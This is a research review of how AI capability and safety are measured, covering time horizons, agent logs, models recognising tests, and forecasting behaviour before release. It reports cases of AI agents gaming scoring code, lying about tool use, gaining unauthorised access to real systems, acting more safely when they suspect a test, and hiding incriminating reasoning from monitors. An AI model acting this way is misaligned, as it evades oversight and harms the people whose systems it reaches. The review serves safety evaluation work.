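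A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of similar length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer may find that useless, but an attacker who can choose among targets may need only the tasks on which the model always succeeds.

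METR is more confident in the trend than in any single time horizon. Task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000, so an error of a factor of two or three in the timings barely changes the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis that carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, supports this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled people took on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

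The choice of tasks can also affect the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This complicates decisions about risk, because a threshold concerns one model's level of ability, which METR measures least well.

### METR's figures in late 2026

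By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, the page carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a work week and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

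The update also includes two tests of work that a program can't easily mark, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, so the time horizon may be rising fastest on the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark.

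METR has also proposed a measure that does not fix the budget in advance, called the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the amount of spending at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that amount. METR tried the method on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, a figure based on interviews with two contributors and a model's estimates of the effort involved. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

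### Records of AI at work

AI companies have begun to publish data on how their agents perform in daily research. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March 2026, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13% (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, from the Russian technology site iXBT, 2026). The success rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

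These rates are far below what would be expected from METR's chart. A model with a horizon of 40 hours and the same slope as Opus 4.6 should complete about 82% of 3-hour tasks, compared with OpenAI's 46%. With that slope, a 46% success rate on 3-hour tasks implies a horizon of 2.3 hours, about 17 times shorter. (The same curve predicts 36% for 6-hour tasks, close to OpenAI's 35%.) The curves are so shallow that a less than twofold difference in success rates corresponds to a 17-fold difference in horizons, so comparing horizons makes the gap look larger than comparing success rates does.

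In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% success horizon at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. His estimates on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam concludes that the METR chart is badly misleading about real work. But he extrapolated his METR-scale estimates from a general index of AI ability, and part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. An insider may finish in one hour what takes METR's outside contractors several, and Naam says METR thought the difference could be as much as tenfold.

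Field data have a selection problem of their own, because staff choose which tasks to give an agent. If they give better agents harder tasks, the success rate will understate the improvement. If they withhold tasks they expect an agent to fail, the success rate will overstate how well the agent could do across all their work. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as its models improved.

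Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on a fixed set of real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19% in METR's early experiment with working programmers. That figure describes the models of early 2025, and METR published an update to the study in February 2026, so the 19% is no guide to current tools.

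Unreliable agents can still make a large difference in aggregate. In its November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI-assisted research probably caused most of the acceleration. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI speeding up its own development), notes that Anthropic redacted some of the key findings, so outsiders can't check the whole argument. A twofold speed-up is compatible with a success rate below one half if failed attempts take little effort to discard. OpenAI's agents now work 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. A developer would therefore be wrong to infer from the 46% success rate that its agents could not yet accelerate dangerous research.

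### What the logs add to a score

A pass rate doesn't show how an agent passed or why it failed. The log-analysis paper, by researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, collects cases in which reading the record of an agent's steps changed how its score should be interpreted.

Some agents took shortcuts. Hacking agents found challenge solutions on blogs, coding agents copied repairs from later versions of the project, and others altered the scoring code so that it reported success. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such runs before it publishes a horizon. Finding shortcuts isn't enough to show that a score is inflated, because they add little to the pass rate if almost all of them occur in runs that failed anyway.

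Broken test environments make models look less capable than they are. Tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some evaluations, and supplying missing tools often improved performance by over 10%. A scoring bug in one of METR's task sets led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Graders may also record a refusal as a failure. This is particularly misleading in a test of dangerous abilities, because a user who gets past the refusal may find that the model can still do the task.

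A single bottleneck can hide a lot of progress. Web agents, for example, kept failing at pop-ups and CAPTCHAs even as their other skills improved. If an agent completes nine steps of an attack but always fails at the tenth, its pass rate is zero, and that rate could rise sharply once someone does the tenth step by hand. Developers can use logs to report how far the agent got.

The paper's worked example is τ-Bench Airline, in which agents serve simulated airline customers. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They used these tasks to write instructions for two judge models, which reviewed the logs, and then checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.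 Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent passed five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The method was better suited to finding tasks wrongly marked as failed than tasks wrongly marked as passed, so the corrected figure could be somewhat too high.

The logs also showed a weakness that the corrected score would have missed. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Real customers who learned that persistence worked would presumably try it more often than the simulated ones did.

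## Models that recognise they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its results show little about what it will do when nobody is testing it. This error depends on the model recognising the test, whereas a vague task is harder than a clear one whether or not the model notices the vagueness.

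If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the resulting error is systematic, and running more tests of the same kind does not reduce it. Observing no failures in 3,000 independent trials puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the model's failure rate in tests it can recognise, but its failure rate elsewhere could be much higher.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of test runs and a share b of real uses. Let its rate of unsafe behaviour be u₁ when it suspects a test and u₀ when it doesn't. If suspicion has the same effect in both places, then:

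unsafe rate in use − unsafe rate in the test = (a − b) × (u₀ − u₁)

A model might be unsafe in 10% of runs when it suspects nothing and 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of the test runs and never in real use, the developer will measure 6% when the rate in use is 10%. The measurement will be accurate if the model is just as suspicious in real use, or if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour. It will be too high if the model behaves less safely when it thinks its surroundings aren't real. Researchers therefore need to know both how often models suspect a test and how that changes their behaviour.

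### Remarks, questions and internal signals

Researchers usually measure awareness by having a language model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". Models sometimes suspect a test in ordinary use too, so the rate on tests needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its Beam model made such remarks on safety tests and on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The rates were similar, except on tests that tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. Reflection AI adds that a lack of remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware.

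A tester can also ask the model afterwards whether it was in a test, and the answers may suggest the opposite trend from its unprompted remarks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 11.0% of cases and identified evaluations 12.5% of the time when asked. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.3% and 45.5%. Counting only spontaneous remarks would suggest that awareness had fallen by about four fifths. The answers are also imperfect evidence, because the question can prompt the model to look for signs of a test that it may have missed while working.

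A third method looks for awareness in the model's internal activity, using a probe, which is a simple formula fitted to that activity to score how test-like a situation appears to the model. Researchers grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes scored above 0.7 on all six models studied. According to the study, a model may also distinguish tests from real conversations internally while rarely mentioning it. But the test prompts came from three benchmarks and the real ones from WildChat, so the probes may have detected differences in style instead.

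Anthropic has used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. According to the blogger jeibros, the company found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested in under 1% of real user transcripts and 16% to 26% of safety-test transcripts. Anthropic warns that such tools can produce false statements, and researchers have had no way to check the output because nobody knows when a model has silently recognised a test.

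Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to signal when it believes it is being evaluated. They used about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe this. Further training taught the model to keep using the sign but stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. It then used the sign on 99.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on 14.8% of WildChat prompts. When the researchers told the model it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every set of prompts they tried.

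They then tested three families of detectors, all built on the original model so that none could learn what the sign meant. Across four sets of prompts, the best detector in each family had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72, and all three performed close to chance on one of the sets. This was a fairly easy test, because the model mostly reacted to exam-style questions and used the sign on only 2.6% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The evidence comes from one model. Because the sign is itself a way of stating awareness, a model that gave no outward sign might be even harder to detect.

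### What gives a test away

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish two things that can make a model suspect it is being tested. One is the task, such as a request to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. The other is the environment, which may contain implausible users or fake-looking tool output. They tested GPT-5 and three Anthropic models as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where each had chances to sabotage safety research. Another model simulated the users and tools.

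To tell the two sources apart, the researchers collected real coding sessions by the institute's staff and reran the same tasks in their simulation. If a model can tell the reruns from the real sessions, something in the simulated environment must reveal the test. The three Anthropic models mostly couldn't. When shown one transcript of each kind and asked to pick the test, the best of them, a preview of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were much better at telling the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes.

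Suspicion that comes from the task may not distort the test. If real work of the same kind would make the model equally suspicious, a equals b in the formula and the error disappears. But nobody can measure b for work that companies don't yet give to models, which includes many of the high-stakes tasks that safety tests imitate. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was, so a more realistic scenario alone may not solve the problem. Replaying real past conversations avoids part of the problem because users actually set those tasks.

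Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first and 12.7% when it couldn't, compared with 36.3% and 26.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. Mentioning a possible test also doesn't show that a model believed it was in one, since models often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the scenario were real. The researchers warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it, and their tests could miss such a model.

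The measured rate of test awareness also depends on which attempts testers count. In this study, the model running the simulation could go back and try a different approach when the tested model mentioned a test, so counting only the final attempt gives a lower rate than counting every attempt. Souly and colleagues separately measured awareness in the final attempt, in any attempt and on average over all attempts.

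Some apparent awareness of being tested is only recognition of a format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to sort 500 conversations into tests and real use. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

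The researchers then used 5,733 prompts from tests and real use, with both exam-like and casual wording in each group. The best score fell to 0.622. One of Google's Gemma models dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which suggests that it had been recognising exam-like wording rather than tests. None of the 37 models had more than 32 billion parameters, so larger and newer models may well recognise subtler cues.

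### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Models often behave more safely in runs where they say they suspect a test. Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, gave six models eleven laboratory and household tasks that each combined a harmless instruction with a hidden hazard, such as putting down a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. The settings ranged from a question in a chat to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm. In early versions, models often suspected a test when they met a hazard immediately, so Alt put one or two routine tasks first. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two open models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning suggested suspicion.

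Suspicion may not have caused this difference. Across the models whose reasoning Alt could read, suspicion appeared in 19% of the episodes that called for a single answer but only 6% of those with step-by-step control. The open models were also much more dangerous when they controlled the robot step by step. A hypothetical model might act unsafely in 20% of single-answer episodes and 75% of step-by-step ones, whether or not it suspects a test. With Alt's mix of two single-answer episodes for every step-by-step one, and the same rates of suspicion, that model would be unsafe in 27.5% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 40% of the others. Alt's comparison appears to pool the settings, so the mix could explain much of the gap. Comparing episodes within each setting would help to settle the matter.

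Models that suspect they are being tested don't always act more cautiously. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer. It then decided that it was probably meant to follow the instruction, and mixed two chemicals that together give off chlorine gas.

An experiment that changes only the wording of a prompt can give better evidence than a comparison of this kind. Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 models, which complied with an average of 18.0% of them. Compliance fell to 12.2% when the prompt also said that the situation was real, and to 13.2% when it said instead that a grader would assess the response. The wording presumably caused these changes, but belief in a test can't be the whole explanation, because saying the situation was real had a similar effect. Models may take either sentence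 as a sign that their answer matters.

In a smaller experiment on one DeepSeek model, describing a task as hypothetical instead of real cut outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. The model's reasoning contained about twice as many signs of evaluation awareness in the hypothetical version, so in this experiment greater awareness coincided with less caution.

Researchers can also intervene inside the model by steering, the technique that Angell and colleagues used to make an unsafe copy. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more. This could mean that awareness of being tested had been restraining the model. However, the same patterns might also support refusal directly,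 and suppressing them would then make the model less safe even if awareness had no effect.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found evidence of this problem in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They identified the 5,000 neurons (single units in the network) whose activity differed most when the model remarked on being tested. Holding these neurons at their usual level for other text nearly eliminated the remarks and also reduced refusals, but the absence of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. When the researchers preserved the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, refusals fell only about half as much, and the remarks stayed rare. Someone running a simple steering experiment would have attributed the entire fall to a change in awareness.

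Other experiments edit the model's reasoning rather than its internal workings. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about tests changed how often models took covert actions. They cite another by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff that found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Because a model may still recognise a test after its remark about the test is deleted, these experiments can show the effect of the remarks but not of the recognition itself.

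The studies disagree partly because some change the prompt, some change the model's written remarks about being tested, and some change its internal state. Together they give good evidence that cues about a test change what some models do, but much weaker evidence about how much of that change comes from recognising the test. The size and even the direction of the effect vary between models. Nayan and colleagues compared their measures of awareness and its effects across models, and only one of 15 correlations was significant. A developer therefore can't use the rate of such remarks in a test to correct the score.

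### Real systems taken for simulations

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The company later found a fourth case. The instructions for each exercise said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

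Anthropic at first attributed the incidents largely to the models' belief that their targets were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Investigators showed each piece of tool output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only 1% as a sign of the real internet. For an internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period in which it considered the question. Both models could recognise the evidence but discounted it during the task.

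Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed without checking that the exercise covered it.

Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from two points in the incident after adding evidence that the systems were real. From one of these points, the added evidence raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. A model's remarks about its situation can therefore change a great deal while its actions stay the same, which is another reason not to treat those remarks as a measure of belief. When the investigators added an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, the model never took the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

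The remarks also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to the mistake, though it did not find a definite cause. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure whether it is in one may lean towards concluding that it is.

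To test other models, Anthropic built simulated exercises that had no solution within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, which was correct in these exercises. The results can't show whether the newer models would have stopped if the systems had been real. Anthropic says the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour.

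Testers sometimes discard runs in which the model appears to recognise a test, as Reflection AI did when it audited Beam for signs that the model might resist human control. This removes some behaviour that may not occur in real use, but it can also remove the most important evidence. Opus 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where it said the environment was a simulation, so discarding all such runs would have cut the rate of these actions from 31% to zero. After the 2026 incidents, developers can't assume that a model that is reckless in what it calls a simulation will be careful in the real world, because it may fail to tell the two apart. Developers who discard such runs should therefore report the rate both with and without them.

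## Forecasting behaviour in deployment and checking the forecast

Developers can't check a typical evaluation score against real use, because it doesn't predict anything they could count after release. A refusal rate, for example, doesn't show how many harmful answers users will get. In deployment simulation, a developer uses a new model to replay real past conversations, counts the misbehaviour to forecast how much will occur after release, and then checks the forecast against real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

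### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent traffic to its current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in software that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
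4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes a grading procedure for each, and records the share of replies that show it. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders score real conversations. The developer checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

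The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, of which eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tool use. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded all the replies.

Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered a first set before release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a revised set on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes the next day, so they made the revised forecasts without knowing the results, although the model was already in use.

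They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumes each behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the previous one.

### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI also uses challenging prompts to test for some types of disallowed content. The rates of these types changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was right for 84% of changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

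The difference between 92% and 54% comes from five cases, three of which concern extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts on extremism, so the forecast from them was always a tie, which counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the scores are 9 of 10 and 7 of 10. A test that no longer separates models has a real weakness, but a different one from predicting a difference in the wrong direction.

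Whether a rate will rise or fall is also easier to predict than the rate itself. The researchers compared simulated rates for the old and new models, so any error that multiplied both rates by the same factor cancelled out.

The forecast rates followed the real ones fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale (1 is perfect) over 60 pairs of forecast and outcome. But some behaviours are always far more common than others, so any sensible forecast would correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

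### Forecasts that failed

The simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast with a standard penalty, where p is the predicted rate and r is the real one:

penalty = −[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)]

The penalty is smallest when p equals r. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. A test of whether it was better on average gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no evidence that it was. Nor does the test show that the two methods are equally good, because a few common behaviours dominate the average. A 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts added more to the simulation's penalty than a 21-fold error on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

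| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. For the last three behaviours in the table, it forecast rates below GPT-5.2's, but the real rates rose. For GPT-5.4, the simulation and the no-change assumption both had a median error of about a factor of 1.5, but the simulation's worst error was a factor of 21, compared with about 5 for the no-change assumption. Five of the simulation's 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the dangerous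 direction.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. It was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for only 3 of the other 9. This is less impressive than it sounds, because selecting behaviours whose rates changed puts a no-change forecast at a disadvantage. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change.

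The simulation forecast rates better than challenging prompts did for 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts they had registered before release, the same comparison gives p = 0.13. They also found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. They disclosed both mistakes, which had made their method look better.

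### Unrealistic software or changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated software differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model differently. To separate these, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own release. The total error is then a product:

forecast ÷ real rate = conversation error × environment error

Conversation error is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on old conversations divided by its simulated rate on new ones. The model and the software are the same in both cases, so only the conversations can cause a difference. Environment error is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on the new conversations divided by its real rate, which isolates the effect of the software.

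Conversation error never exceeded a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. The two errors can also cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

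The problem persisted in the next release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warned of "significant biases" in some estimates, because simulated and real rates still differed for the same model on the same kind of traffic. It added that removing personal details from conversations may have caused false positives for fabricated facts.

The real rate of a typical behaviour also varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, though changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this. Recent conversations may therefore give better forecasts than a long historical sample.

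### Whether the model notices

Conversations simulated by replay contain few of the clues that reveal ordinary tests. Williams and colleagues checked this by having a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether each transcript came from a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the share judged to be tests was at least 98.9% for every group of traditional tests, 5.4% for real conversations and 5.1% for simulated ones.

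The model's reasoning showed a similar pattern. On two groups of alignment tests, it stated that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how others would grade or oversee it in 62% and 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Both were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in the alignment tests as in real conversations. In the simulation, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations.

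This was a favourable case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, a different model would have written the earlier replies, and the new model might notice this. The measures could also miss recognition that the model does not express.

### Agents that use tools

Long agent tasks are harder to replay than chats. An agent may call hundreds of tools, and each result can depend on files or services that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast.

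OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used its coding agent, Codex. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then had to pick the real continuation from a pair containing one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

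OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applied the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about use by its own staff rather than as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

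The simulation was less convincing this time. The judge mistook Astra's simulated continuation for the real one in 42.6% of cases. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so part of the gap may be because Astra is more suspicious in any setting. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of evaluation awareness in the next version of Astra, so the problem may grow.

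Simulated tools also leave some failures untested. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar method for customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank. The method caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before release. But the simulation uses made-up responses for any tool that would change something, so it can't show delays, lasting changes to data or other side effects of the agent's actions.

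### What the forecasts leave out

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Extrapolating to rare failures, or sampling in a way that makes them more likely and then correcting for the bias, could lower that limit.

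Neither approach would reveal failures that depend on a new ability or tool, because old conversations don't involve it. Tests designed to provoke a particular failure are still necessary. In the Astra simulation, no action reached the highest level of severity. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise.

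The ChatGPT study also excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, Codex, software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who intend harm may well prefer some of these options, so the measured rates of misuse in particular could be too low.

Checking a forecast against real traffic doesn't reveal errors in the grader, because the same grader scores both. If it misses half of all cases, both rates are half what they should be and the forecast looks just as accurate. False alarms can make a bad forecast look good. Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and the forecast would be 2 with an accurate grader. If the grader adds 50 false alarms per 100,000 to each, the rates become 60 and 52, and a fivefold error looks like one of about 15%.

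Some of the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there.

New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to count. The audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic found none, and Williams and colleagues conclude that any new kind occurs in at most about 1 in 35,000 replies. A behaviour that common should appear 20 times in their sample of 700,000, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This conclusion depends on the audit finding every behaviour that appears at least ten times, and there is little evidence that it does. The audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

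OpenAI tested its coding monitor more directly before releasing GPT-5.5. To imitate an unknown misbehaviour, it deleted the description of a known one from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of serious cases at the second of its four severity levels or higher, but it rated fewer than half at the third level, and staff mainly review cases at the third level or above. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes another way to find unlisted failures after release, by looking at how users respond to the model.

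### Forecasts by outsiders

Outside researchers, who can't see private conversations, can replay public ones instead. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

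Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Old chats are much less useful for forecasting how agents behave. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most relevant to agents as for the others.

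Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Among the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). Since Petri is meant to test high-stakes misbehaviour, this close match may mean that both rankings mostly reflect general quality.

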